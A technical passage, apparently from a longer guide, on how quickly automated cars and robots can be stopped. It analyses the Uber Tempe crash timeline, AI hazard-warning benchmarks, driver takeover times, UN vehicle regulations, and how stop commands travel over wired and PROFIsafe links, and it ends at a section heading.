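The first term is the usual braking distance, and the other two account for the gradual build-up of braking. At 44 mph, or 19.7 m/s, they give 27.6 + 13.8 − 0.6 = 40.8 metres. The car would cover that distance in about 2.1 seconds, so automatic braking had to begin that long before impact to stop short of the pedestrian. The software detected the emergency 0.9 seconds too late for that. Even without the suppression, the software could not have stopped the car in time within its own limits.

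Those limits made braking smoother and more comfortable, but here they made the deadline for braking a second earlier. Police tests found that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², on that road. At that rate, it needed 21.4 metres to stop, so full braking could have started as late as 1.1 seconds before impact. The software detected the emergency just before that point, but if the brakes had taken even a tenth of a second to build up, that would have used up the margin.

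Based on the recorded speeds, braking immediately at 1.2 seconds before impact, within the original limits, would still have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 35 mph. The reduction is small because the car would have struck her before braking reached its maximum. The software was instead designed to sound an alert and slow gradually if maximum permitted braking could not prevent a collision.

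Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It applied in any emergency that needed braking beyond the limits, and gave the software time to verify the hazard or find another path, or the operator time to take over. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The delay acted as a persistence filter when waiting was most dangerous, since a car at 43 mph travels about 19 metres in a second.

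The design relied on the operator to intervene during the one-second suppression, but the software gave no alert when it began. An audible warning at 1.2 seconds would have come too late for a person to stop the car, but it would have shortened the alerting stage by a second. It would also have carried less risk than braking, because a false alarm doesn't cause a violent manoeuvre.

The operator steered 0.18 seconds after the alert but had already been looking at the road for about 0.8 seconds when it sounded, so the steering cannot be credited to the alert. The car's speed dropped from 43.8 to 40.5 mph, but the car was already slowing for a planned right turn, and NTSB could not establish whether the emergency slowdown began before the operator took over.

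The evidence supports several possible times for hazard onset, the start of the measurement. The next table compares them with the moment of recognition, 1.2 seconds before impact, and the latest moment for automatic braking, 2.1 seconds before impact.

| Onset rule | Seconds before impact | Time to recognition (s) | Time left to start automatic braking (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear line of sight, and first radar return | 5.6 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
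| Within an attentive driver's usual field of view | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Visible on the forward video | About 2 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found the visibility considerably better than it appeared on the video. Starting the clock at the video's first view of the pedestrian would therefore start it too late, and would lead to the conclusion that the software took 0.8 seconds and never had a chance to stop. The 3.9-second figure accounts for the curve in the road, since drivers leaving a curve don't usually scan beyond their own lane. Physical onset was earlier than all of these. At 5.6 seconds the pedestrian was already about 10 feet past the median kerb, a distance that takes roughly two seconds to walk.

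NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of the 3.9-second point. That appears to subtract the whole 2.1 seconds the car would take to stop. Only half the stopping time should count, as in the aisle, which leaves about 2.8 seconds. The published figure is therefore cautious by nearly a second. (Its 2.1 seconds is the duration of a full stop, and matches the latest automatic braking time only by coincidence.)

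Volvo, the car's maker, had fitted its own collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulation of the crash, the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and braking started 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. In the 17 successful runs, slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. This is less demanding than stopping short of the person, but it depends on the person continuing to move. The simulation also assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

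Uber later removed the suppression, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With the new jerk limit alone, a car travelling at 44 mph would still have to start braking about 1.6 seconds before impact to stop in time, but the software had recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The more important change was to path prediction, which now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed and allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks. In Uber's simulation, the revised software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before.

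Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression, but at the time it was testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. The result doesn't show what would happen at 45 mph on busier roads.

### Earlier alerts and false alarms

Better recognition can make alerts earlier without making them less accurate, which lowering the alert threshold usually can't do. Zhao and colleagues measured the difference by testing 13 AI models on 481 videos of developing accidents and 259 videos without a hazard. The models saw only past and current frames. On the strictest measure, a model's first warning counted as correct only if it identified the right danger and came after onset and at least one second before the accident.

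The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, managed this in 20.0 percent of the accident videos. It gave some warning at least a second before the accident in 93.6 percent, but many of its first warnings came before there was visible evidence of danger. Models that scored higher on the strictest measure also tended to raise more false alarms (correlation 0.64). The more sensitive models missed fewer accidents, but most of the warnings they gained were premature. The proportion of well-timed first warnings stayed between 9 and 31 percent.

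The setting affects warning accuracy as much as the model does. In home and surveillance videos, Claude Opus 4.7 timed its first warning correctly in 56.2 percent of accidents and gave false alarms in 22.7 percent of safe videos. In driving videos, the figures were 6.2 and 81.9 percent, with an average of 38.9 false warnings per safe clip. Pedestrians are often near moving cars, whereas a person lying on the floor at home is unusual. Companies have released stronger models since these tests in spring 2026, so the scores may not reflect current performance, but any detector still has to distinguish dangerous traffic from ordinary traffic that looks much the same.

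An alert also needs enough lead time to be useful. Among first warnings that came between onset and the accident, the median lead was 1.7 seconds, and 35.1 percent came less than a second before the accident. The researchers excluded computing time from these figures to assess reasoning separately from speed. The fastest model had a median response time of 3.5 seconds, which would delay a warning with the median lead until 1.8 seconds after the accident.

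Farooq and colleagues include the time needed to respond in their definition of a useful warning. The required lead time is the sum of the reaction time, the braking time and a safety margin. A warning with less lead time is too late, and one that exceeds the requirement by more than a chosen allowance of one to five seconds is too early. For example, a robot moving at 1 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 0.5 seconds to stop. With 0.5 seconds each for reaction and the safety margin, the required lead time is 1.5 seconds. If the allowance is two seconds, a useful warning comes between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds before the unsafe situation begins.

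Their results also show why overall accuracy is a poor measure of hazard detection. The best configuration classified 73 percent of frames correctly, but 72 percent of all frames were safe, so answering "safe" every time would have done almost as well. In all 96 configurations, the models identified at most 1.06 percent of the unsafe frames. These were small general-purpose models with no training on the task. The prompt also did not give them the distances that defined "unsafe", so some of the failure may be due to the models applying a different threshold.

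Repeated false alarms can also reduce an operator's trust in real alerts. A test that measures only how early a system warns will favour a system that warns constantly, so the test also needs to include hours of ordinary operation without a hazard.

### HomeSafe-Bench and the cost of stopping late

*HomeSafe-Bench* contains 438 videos of household robots doing something dangerous, such as knocking over a chair or putting a sealed container in a microwave. Pu and colleagues produced the videos with a physics simulator and a video generator. For each hazard, they marked the onset, the point of no return (after which harm is highly probable), and the impact. The intervention deadline is 0.2 seconds before the point of no return. An alert between onset and that deadline receives full credit, and later alerts receive less.

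The researchers tested 16 existing models and their own system, HD-Guard. A small, fast model in HD-Guard classifies each frame as green, yellow or red. Red stops the robot immediately, while yellow triggers a check by a larger, slower model as the fast one continues classifying frames. The table gives selected results as percentages of all videos.

| System | Reported a hazard | Alert before onset | Alert between onset and deadline | Missed |
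|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 97.0 | 53.9 | 22.2 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.6 | 66.9 | 14.8 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.1 | 37.9 | 13.9 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 51.4 | 10.7 | 7.3 | 55.5 |
| HD-Guard | 86.5 | 24.9 | 15.1 | 32.2 |

InternVL3.5-8B had the best overall score, but more than half of its alerts came too early. HD-Guard gave fewer premature alerts and more late ones. Its reported and missed percentages add up to almost 119, which suggests that in about 19 percent of videos it reported the hazard only after the harm occurred. Every video in the benchmark contains a hazard, so the results don't show how often any of these systems would stop a robot that was behaving safely.

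HD-Guard's overall score rose from 23.5 out of 100 when it sampled one frame per second to 25.0 at five, then fell to 24.9 at ten. In normal operation, it samples once a second while it rates the scene green and five times a second after a yellow or red result. A hazard that appears during a green period can therefore go unsampled for almost a second.

HD-Guard's average computing delay was 3.10 seconds, compared with 6.25 seconds for Qwen3-Omni, a larger single model. Pu and colleagues argue that HD-Guard's tendency to react early, by 2.39 seconds on average, compensates for the delay. However, the average delay is still 0.7 seconds longer than the average head start, and an early alert in one video does not make up for a late alert in another.

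In one case, a robot watering a plant misjudged the distance and spilled water on a radio. HD-Guard recognised the hazard and issued a stop command at 2.33 seconds. The water reached the radio at 2.60 seconds. The robot stopped at 3.89 seconds, 1.56 seconds after the command and 1.29 seconds after the damage began. The slower model finished its analysis at 8.11 seconds and judged the action safe.

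The researchers attribute the late stop to accumulated engineering latency, but they don't divide the 1.56 seconds into stages, so the delay could lie in transmission, acceptance or braking. The full 1.56 seconds is almost eight times the 0.2 seconds that the benchmark allows between the intervention deadline and the point of no return. This robot could therefore stop more than a second too late even if the alert received a full score.

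The same stopping delay can make a "premature" alert useful. In another video, a robot lowers frozen food into hot oil, with hazard onset at 3.6 seconds and the point of no return at 4.0. InternVL3.5-8B issued a stop alert at 2.0 seconds, which the benchmark counts as premature, and HD-Guard issued one at 4.12. If stopping again took 1.56 seconds, the command would have to come by 2.44 seconds, more than a second before onset. The early alert would then have prevented the harm, although the model's stated reason was wrong, and any alert in the benchmark's ideal window would have come too late. A robot that stops this slowly needs either a faster stop or a rule that keeps frozen food away from hot oil.

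## From alert to operator awareness and action

In drill A, the supervisor took 1.6 seconds after the alarm to work out what was wrong and press the button, more than half of the total time. Most research on this interval concerns drivers, because a car that drives itself for part of a journey may have to hand control back to someone who has been watching a film.

### From noticing to moving

Between t2 and t4, the operator notices the alert, looks at the scene, understands it, decides what to do, and moves a hand or foot. Testers can observe some of these steps much better than others.

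| Step | What testers can record | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A change in gaze, posture or activity after the alert | Whether the alert caused it |
| Looking | Where the eyes point, from an eye tracker or cabin camera | Whether the operator took in what was there |
| Understanding | Answers to questions about the scene, or an action that suits the hazard | The exact moment of understanding |
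| Deciding | Nothing directly | When the operator decided |
| Moving | Hands on the wheel, steering beyond 2 degrees, brake pedal beyond 10 percent | Whether it was the right movement |

Liang and colleagues describe the steering and pedal thresholds as the usual signs of a driver's first conscious input. The thresholds screen out the small movements a hand makes as it settles on the wheel.

A log can show when a system sent an alert, but not when anyone noticed it. In the Tempe crash, the operator was already looking at the road when the alert sounded. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, a peppermint scent that accompanied an audible takeover request in a driving simulator. An experimenter sprayed the scent when the software cued them, and people in a pilot test noticed it about three seconds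 later. Drivers later reported smelling the scent in 8 of 13 trials when the cue coincided with the sound, but in only 2 of 8 when the cue came three seconds before it. Technical problems left 33 usable trials out of 54, too few to show which timing works better, but the results do show that a logged alert may never have reached the person. A supervisor wearing ear protection can miss an audible alert too.

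The steps also overlap. A driver can reach for the wheel while still looking for the cause of the alert, so the times for the separate steps may not add up to the total time.

### Why hands on the wheel do not show understanding

Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which drivers got their hands to the wheel in about the same time whether the situation was simple or complicated, and suggest that the movement is largely a reflex. Because a complicated scene takes longer to understand, hands-on-wheel time can't be a measure of how long drivers take to understand the scene.

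Drivers may also take control before they have finished what they were doing. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) analysed 87 drivers in simulators at University College London and Loughborough University. Each driver did eight automated motorway drives, six of them with an activity such as watching a film, playing Tetris on a phone or moving cotton balls from a bag to a cup to imitate eating popcorn. After two to four minutes, a beep and a visual alert told the driver to take over. The instructions were to do so "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so".

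At UCL, only 12 percent of the Tetris players stopped the game and put the phone away. Many drove on with the music still playing from the passenger seat, and some tried again to turn it off while driving. Eye trackers showed that after the alert, drivers looked mainly at the road ahead and the speedometer and rarely checked their mirrors.

At Loughborough, 83 percent of the Tetris players put the phone away. Drivers there had to say "Ready to drive" and wait for a researcher to give them control, while drivers at UCL took control simply by steering or using the pedals. Having to say they were ready may have prompted the Loughborough drivers to put the phone away first. Their mean takeover time after Tetris was 5.25 seconds, compared with 4.58 at UCL, so the requirement may have added about 0.7 seconds. Loughborough had only 24 drivers and a different simulator, so this comparison is weak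 evidence, but a robot team could easily test the effect of requiring operators to say they are ready.

The Department for Transport describes an experiment by Lu and colleagues (2017) that measured how long people take to become aware of the traffic around them. Participants watched traffic videos of different lengths and then reconstructed the positions of the cars on a three-lane road. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and at least 20 seconds to judge the other cars' speeds relative to their own. By comparison, drivers in takeover studies typically make their first deliberate input after about three seconds.

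Some actions require less awareness than others, so these figures don't mean that every driver needs 20 seconds. A driver can brake safely for a stopped lorry without knowing where every other car is, but changing lanes requires knowing what is alongside and behind. The test for awareness therefore has to match the action. The warehouse supervisor needs to know which robot is in trouble and that it must stop, and can ignore the other eleven.

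A robot team could adapt Lu's method to estimate t3. Testers would pause the drill at different times after the alert, using a new run for each pause, and ask which robot is dangerous and what should happen to it. If 95 percent of supervisors answer correctly at 1.5 seconds but only 60 percent do at 1.0, then 1.5 seconds is a reasonable estimate of t3 for all but the slowest supervisors. Pausing a simulation to ask such questions is an established method called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. However, testers can't measure stopping time in a paused run, and people who expect questions may watch more carefully than usual.

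Questionnaires after the run avoid the interruption, but they measure how aware people believe they were. Researchers can also look for behaviour that only makes sense if the person has understood the situation. The Department for Transport study timed how long drivers took to slow down for roadworks, or to speed up when congestion cleared. A driver who grabs the wheel at once but doesn't slow down for the roadworks has probably not understood the reason for the alert. This measure overestimates the time to awareness because it includes the time the car takes to change speed.

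Sometimes a person acts before understanding the hazard, which puts t4 before t3. Testers can log both the first input and the first input that suits the hazard, and use the latter as t4. If the supervisor presses the wrong robot's button after one second and the right robot's button after three, the override began at three seconds.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. According to Liang and colleagues, the mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

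Drivers took over sooner in urgent situations, and when the alert used sound or vibration rather than only a visual signal. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. Drivers were also quicker if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. Supervisors' response times in repeated drills are therefore a poor guide to how quickly they would respond to a real alarm after months without one, and testers should report first attempts separately.

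Liang and colleagues tabulate two experiments. In one, by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level, so it had a smaller effect than the complexity of the scene. In the other, by Yoon and colleagues, drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds after a visual alert and 1.88 seconds after a visual alert with vibration. Adding sound gave no further improvement.

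The Department for Transport study found longer times, perhaps because it gave drivers 30 seconds and told them to wait until they felt ready. These are the results from UCL:

| Activity before the alert | Mean takeover time (s) | Standard deviation (s) |
|---|---|---|
| None, in congestion | 3.08 | 2.70 |
| None, before roadworks | 3.12 | 2.12 |
| Drinking water | 3.11 | 1.91 |
| Pretending to eat popcorn | 4.02 | 3.12 |
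| Film on a mounted phone | 4.28 | 3.43 |
| Magazine | 4.33 | 3.39 |
| Word search or sudoku | 4.43 | 2.19 |
| Tetris on a handheld phone | 4.58 | 3.18 |

The study's summary links phone use to quicker takeovers, because people didn't stop to put the phone away. The averages don't support that link, since Tetris had the longest mean takeover time at both sites.

**The slow tail.** Takeover times across both sites ranged from 0.70 to 24.40 seconds. Such times are typically right-skewed, meaning most people respond fairly quickly and a few take far longer. The standard deviations in the table suggest this skew. They are nearly as large as the means, and since times can't be negative, the extreme ones must be slow.

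The skew matters most for estimating rare, slow responses. With the mean and standard deviation for Tetris, a normal curve would put about 1 driver in 1,900 beyond 15 seconds, while a lognormal curve, a common choice for right-skewed times, would put about 1 in 70 there. Both curves may fit poorly, because several activities produced two or three separate peaks, possibly because some people grab the wheel at once while others tidy up first.

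Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean and standard deviation rise together, so conditions that slow people down on average also make them less predictable. An allowance of two seconds above the mean might cover nearly everyone in an easy situation but miss many people in a hard one. In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang warn that some people take much longer than the study means and that collisions come from these outliers. The human part of an override budget should therefore use a high percentile, such as the 95th or 99th, measured under the hardest conditions the operator is likely to face.

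**Simulator and road.** Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers. That is less than half the 2.72 seconds from the wider literature, much of which relies on simulators, and they advise caution in applying simulator results to the road. The drivers may differ as much as the settings, because people who test automated cars for a manufacturer usually watch the road and expect to intervene, while simulator participants often have a magazine or a game. Road studies also don't always find faster times. The Department for Transport cites one by Eriksson and Stanton with an average of about 3 seconds. No reliable factor converts simulator times into road times, so a team has to measure its own operators on its own machine.

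### What longer budgets do

In takeover research, the "time budget" is the time from the request until the car would reach the point where its automation can no longer cope, if it kept its current speed. Researchers can vary it by giving the warning earlier or later. Gold and colleagues (2013) compared budgets of 5 and 7 seconds at 120 km/h. Liang and colleagues list the results alongside those of similar experiments:

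| Experiment | Budgets tested (s) | Mean takeover times (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues (2013) | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 |
| Clark and Feng (2017) | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 |
| Dogan and colleagues (2021) | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 |
| Huang and Pitts (2022) | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 |
| Shahini and colleagues (2023) | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 |
| Wu and colleagues (2024) | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 |

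Drivers usually take longer to respond when they have more time, though not in every experiment. Given two extra seconds, Gold's drivers waited 0.79 seconds longer before acting, which left the other 1.21 seconds for the manoeuvre. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how urgent the situation feels. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so. Until that research is done, a time measured under a relaxed budget may overstate how long people need in an emergency, and a time measured under a tight budget may reflect a rushed response made with little understanding of the situation.

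If the car is heading for a stationary obstacle, the takeover budget is a time to collision, and the driver must start full braking at least half the stopping time before it runs out. Half the stopping time is 2.1 seconds at 120 km/h and a deceleration of 8 m/s². A 5-second budget therefore leaves 2.9 seconds to start full braking, and the average driver in Gold's experiment had 0.8 seconds to spare. With a 7-second budget, the average driver had 2.0 seconds to spare. With the shorter budget, a driver one second slower than average could not stop in time by braking alone. The actual margins are smaller than these figures, because takeover time ends when the driver starts to steer or brake, and full braking comes later.

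Even 7 seconds may be too short for drivers to understand the situation. Liang and colleagues report that Gold's team found low situation awareness among drivers given that much time.

A budget may also be too long. Liang and colleagues propose that as the budget grows, the outcome improves while drivers gain time to look and plan, then peaks and gradually declines, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. They base this hypothesis on existing studies and recommend simulator experiments to measure the curve.

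Their "outcome" combines safety with comfort, efficiency and driver satisfaction. In their account, safety stays high after the peak, and most of the decline comes from the other three. Evidence on preferences is also mixed. Wan and Wu tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable, while older drivers in a study by Yin and Pan preferred 45 seconds to 15. For an override budget, the false-alarm problem is the main reason to worry about warning too early. An alert that identifies what lies ahead and its distance could reduce that problem without shortening the budget.

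### Fixed and adaptive budgets

Many takeover studies give every driver 7 seconds, and their recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. A fixed budget is easy to test and easy for drivers to learn. After a crash, investigators can check whether the car provided it.

Drivers and situations vary widely, so a budget that suits an alert driver on an empty road may be far too short for someone playing a game in heavy traffic. The suitable budget also depends on speed. Tanshi and Söffker found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

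Liang and colleagues favour an adaptive budget, which the car calculates for each takeover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to carry out the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the prediction. They subtract each study's average takeover time from its recommended budget, which gives an average buffer of 6.00 seconds across ten studies. The average takeover time is 2.65 seconds, and they suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the 6-second figure partly reflects which budgets researchers chose to test. An experiment by Li and colleagues is more informative because it varied the buffer itself. It tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset rate.

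The car also has to predict the takeover time before it sends the request. It could use traffic conditions, sensors in the steering wheel and pedals, and a camera that tracks the driver's gaze. In one passage, Liang and colleagues describe gaze signals as ready for use, but in a table they list the evidence as "emerging". Heart-rate sensors and similar devices are sensitive to noise and movement.

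The budget is supposed to be based on the driver's response time, but it also affects that time. If a car predicts a response time of 2.1 seconds from drivers who had 5 seconds, and then gives its driver 7, Gold's results suggest that the driver will take about 2.9. A prediction model can include the budget as an input, but only if someone has tested drivers over the full range of budgets the car might give.

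An adaptive budget also can't increase the time available before the car reaches a hazard. If a car detects a blocked lane 6 seconds ahead and its driver needs 10 seconds to take over, the calculation only shows that the takeover will fail, and the car must stop by itself. It would be better if the car had slowed down earlier, or had kept the driver from becoming absorbed in another task on a road where its sensors can't detect hazards early enough.

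An adaptive system is also harder to audit, because investigators have to reconstruct why it chose a particular budget. A sensible compromise is a fixed minimum budget that the system can lengthen but never shorten. The minimum protects the driver if the system's prediction is too optimistic, and gives testers one number to verify.

### What the rules allow

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways, where the driver doesn't have to watch the road. The Department for Transport says the driver has at least 10 seconds to take over after a request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to stop safely. For an event the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must send the request early enough to stop before the event if the driver does nothing.

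A car travelling at 68 mph covers about 300 metres in 10 seconds. If it then slows at 2 m/s², it needs another 230 metres to stop, so it needs information about the event more than half a kilometre in advance. A 10-second warning is impossible when someone steps into the road two seconds ahead, so the car's automatic path has to handle that case.

Average takeover times of 3 to 5 seconds are well within the limit, but some drivers in the Department for Transport study needed more than 10. A real car would already have been stopping by then, which is much safer than having no one in control but may still surprise the traffic behind. The regulation also requires the car's own screens to suspend films and other activities as soon as the car issues a takeover request, according to the legal database Lexploria. This requirement does not affect handheld phones.

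**UN Regulation 171** covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible and must supervise throughout. Its times therefore start when the driver stops paying attention, whether or not there is a hazard. The original text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe, sets these latest times for a driver who looks away at more than 10 km/h:

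| Seconds since the driver looked away | What the car must have done |
|---|---|
| 5 | Asked the driver to look at the road |
| 8 | Repeated the request more forcefully, with sound or vibration |
| 13 | Told the driver to take direct control |
| 18 | Begun its response to an unavailable driver |

At 100 km/h, a car travels 500 metres in 18 seconds. A driver whose hands are off the wheel can have even longer, 25 or 30 seconds, before the car itself responds. The first request must come within 5 seconds, or within 10 if the system can confirm that the driver is watching the road. The stronger request may come 10 seconds later, and the car's own response 10 seconds after that.

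If the driver stays unresponsive, the car must stop safely. On a highway, a car with certain lane-changing features must also be able to move towards a slower lane or the emergency lane where this is possible and safe. If inattention triggers more than one such response, the manufacturer must have a way to keep the system off until the next start.

The regulation counts a request to hold the wheel as answered once a hand is on it. It can count a driver as visually engaged again after a glance of as little as 0.2 seconds at a relevant area, although the required time depends on the situation and the manufacturer must guard against repeated short glances away. Such a glance shows that the eyes have moved, but people in Lu's experiment needed at least 7 seconds to rebuild a picture of the traffic. UNECE acknowledges that driver monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement and can't yet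 directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged in driving.

**UN Regulation 185**, which is not yet in force, will cover automated driving systems more broadly, including those in vehicles with no driver. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, a UN News article on the regulation's approval in June 2026, said it was expected to take effect in about a month. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object, the regulation will be adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. A parallel global technical regulation, under a separate agreement, has been in the UN's registry since 24 June 2026.

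Regulation 185 ties the return of control to whether the user is "suitably engaged", and countries are debating what that should mean. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises proposals that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted in autumn 2026. The proposals would replace a requirement for contact with the steering wheel with a requirement that the user be physically able to operate the controls. They would also require the user to have responded appropriately to the transition, which is closer to a test of understanding.

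Other proposals deal with handovers that go wrong. Warnings would have to escalate if the user wasn't re-engaging as expected. The system would give up control gradually and could take it back if the user wasn't driving safely. If there was too little time for a handover, the system would have to bring the vehicle to a low-risk condition without attempting one. These are proposed for later amendments, so the regulation could take effect without any of them.

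### People who supervise robots

A driver who takes over keeps the car moving, but a robot supervisor who presses a stop button usually interrupts someone's work. The supervisor may therefore hesitate even after noticing the danger, for fear of stopping the robot unnecessarily.

*Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) reports this hesitation in workshops where professional dancers improvised with robot arms. Each arm had an operator assigned to its emergency stop. In one session, an arm brushed a dancer's back while its operator, visibly distressed, held a hand over the button but didn't press it. The operator later described feeling uncomfortable but believing that the dancer was taking the risk on purpose.

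In a later incident, the team accidentally played a movement recorded on one arm through the other, which stood in a tighter space next to a resting dancer. The video shows how the response developed:

| Time in the video (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 | The operator's gaze shifts to follow the end of the arm as it moves lower |
| 20 | The dancer pulls both arms in and glances at the operator. The person at the software controls makes a worried noise and stands up |
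| 27 | The arm changes direction and moves quickly towards the dancer's legs |
| 29 | The arm comes close to the dancer's thigh, and the operator presses the button |

The response took 2 seconds if timing starts when the arm changed direction, or 9 seconds if it starts when the others first showed concern. Nobody spoke during that time. The operator may have understood the danger early and hesitated, or understood it only when the arm turned. The video can't show which, so a drill should include questions that distinguish a late t3 from a delay between t3 and t4.

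Dancers sometimes put themselves in danger on purpose, which gave the operator an unusual reason to wait before stopping the robot. But a factory supervisor can also wonder whether a colleague standing close to a robot knows what they are doing. One participant noted that three observers would probably have stopped the robot at three different points. A written rule, such as pressing the button whenever the arm comes within 30 centimetres of someone's body, would take that judgement away from the operator, but it would also have ended many of the dances. Another way to reduce hesitation is to make stopping less disruptive, for example with a pause button that lets the robot resume within seconds.

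A supervisor of several robots also has to find the right one, and alarms can overlap. If two robots raise alarms at the same moment and the supervisor needs 1.6 seconds for each, as in drill A, the total for the robot handled second rises from 2.8 to 4.4 seconds.

Alarms overlap more often as the fleet grows. Suppose 12 robots each raise an average of one alarm an hour, at random times, and each alarm occupies the supervisor for 30 seconds, including the time to check what happened. The supervisor is busy for 6 minutes in every hour, so about 1 alarm in 10 arrives while another is still open. With 36 robots, about 3 in 10 do. Unless the supervisor drops the earlier alarm, these alarms wait an average of 15 seconds or more, which is longer than the 2.4 seconds available in the aisle. A drill that raises one alarm at a time would not measure this delay.

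With a single button that stops the whole fleet, the supervisor doesn't have to find the right robot. But the button also stops eleven robots that were working normally, which gives the supervisor another reason to hesitate.

Remote supervisors of automated vehicles have the same problem, and their roles differ widely. A UK paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs distinguishes remotely disabling the automated system, observing a fleet, giving a vehicle information while it drives itself, and driving it from a distance. The paper also raises the possibility of rules for what a vehicle must do when expected remote support doesn't arrive. Supervisors may be too busy to respond, so a vehicle or robot that requests help needs a time limit after which it acts on its own.

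Operators may not know whether they have pressed the stop button properly. The operator who stopped the robot arm remembered thinking, "my God, I haven't pressed it properly", although the arm had frozen with a loud clunk. An operator in doubt may press again or stare at the button when someone needs help. Benford and colleagues suggest practising with the button beforehand to learn how it feels. A firm click would also help, but it only confirms that the button has moved. A supervisor who can't see the robot needs a signal back from it to know that the command got through.

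## Carrying the stop command to the machine

In drill B, the controller accepted the stop command 0.7 seconds after the supervisor pressed the button. The command's route affects how much of that time it spends in transit and what happens if it never arrives.

### Wires, safety protocols and apps

The simplest route is a hardwired circuit in which current flows through closed contacts in the stop button. Pressing the button opens the contacts, the voltage drops, and the controller treats the drop as a command to stop. A cut cable has the same effect, so it stops the machine instead of silently disabling the button. Standard Bots' *Safety*, a manual for the RO1 robot arm, describes paired safety inputs. A low voltage on either input counts as a stop, so a stray voltage on one wire can't keep the robot running.

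The second route is a safety protocol, which sends the command over a shared or wireless network and adds checks that stop the machine if messages arrive damaged or late. The third is an ordinary app or web page, which sends the command without those checks. A busy tablet or a network queue may delay the message.

Standard Bots gives worst-case times for two of these routes:

| Stop | Detection (ms) | Total response (ms) |
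|---|---|---|
| Wired emergency stop | 50 | 600 |
| Tablet or browser stop | 1,000, depending on the network | 1,600, depending on the network |

Both totals include cutting power to the arm. At the default speed limit of 0.75 m/s, the tool could travel another 75 centimetres during the extra second. A slow network can delay the command beyond the tablet figures, and a network failure may prevent it from arriving at all. An app is fine for pausing a robot between jobs, but a safety stop needs a route with a fixed maximum delay.

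### How a safety protocol makes a network usable

PROFIsafe is a safety protocol for factory networks. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016) calls the network between two safety devices a "black channel". The protocol assumes nothing about how reliable that channel is. The devices at each end do all the checking, so the cables, switches and radio links between them don't need their own safety assessment.

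| What can go wrong | How PROFIsafe catches it |
|---|---|
| A message is missing, repeated or out of order | The receiver expects a particular number for each message |
| A message is late or never arrives | A watchdog, a timer that triggers a stop when it runs out |
| A message reaches the wrong device | Each connection has its own codename |
| Interference changes the contents | A checksum, a number calculated from the contents, no longer matches |

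PROFIsafe uses the checksum to verify the message number without transmitting it. The sender and receiver each generate the same sequence of numbers, starting from a value based on the codename, and include the current number when they calculate the checksum. If a network switch holds an old message and releases it later, the checksum won't match, even if the contents are intact.

The devices exchange messages continuously, even when nobody has pressed anything, and each valid new message restarts the receiver's watchdog timer. If the timer runs out, the receiver replaces the missing data with fail-safe values, normally zeros, which put the machine into its safe state. A person usually has to acknowledge the fault before the machine can restart. An app that sends a message only when someone taps "stop" can't provide this protection, because the absence of a message could mean either that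 the link has failed or that nobody has tapped.

Machines with several computers need watchdogs in both directions. *ZeloS* (Bohn, Siebenrock and colleagues, 2025) describes a 69-kilogram research vehicle with a motor and computer in each of its four drive modules. A central watchdog stops all four modules if a safety-relevant message is late. Each module also stops by itself if it no longer receives commands from the main computer. A separate, certified wireless emergency stop can remove the drive torque.

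A safety protocol can't make up for an unreliable network. Checksums miss a tiny fraction of damaged messages, so the more messages are damaged, the greater the chance that one goes undetected. The OPC Foundation designed its OPC UA Safety protocol to become practically unusable if errors occur more than once every 6, 60 or 600 minutes, depending on the safety level required.

### The PROFIsafe response time

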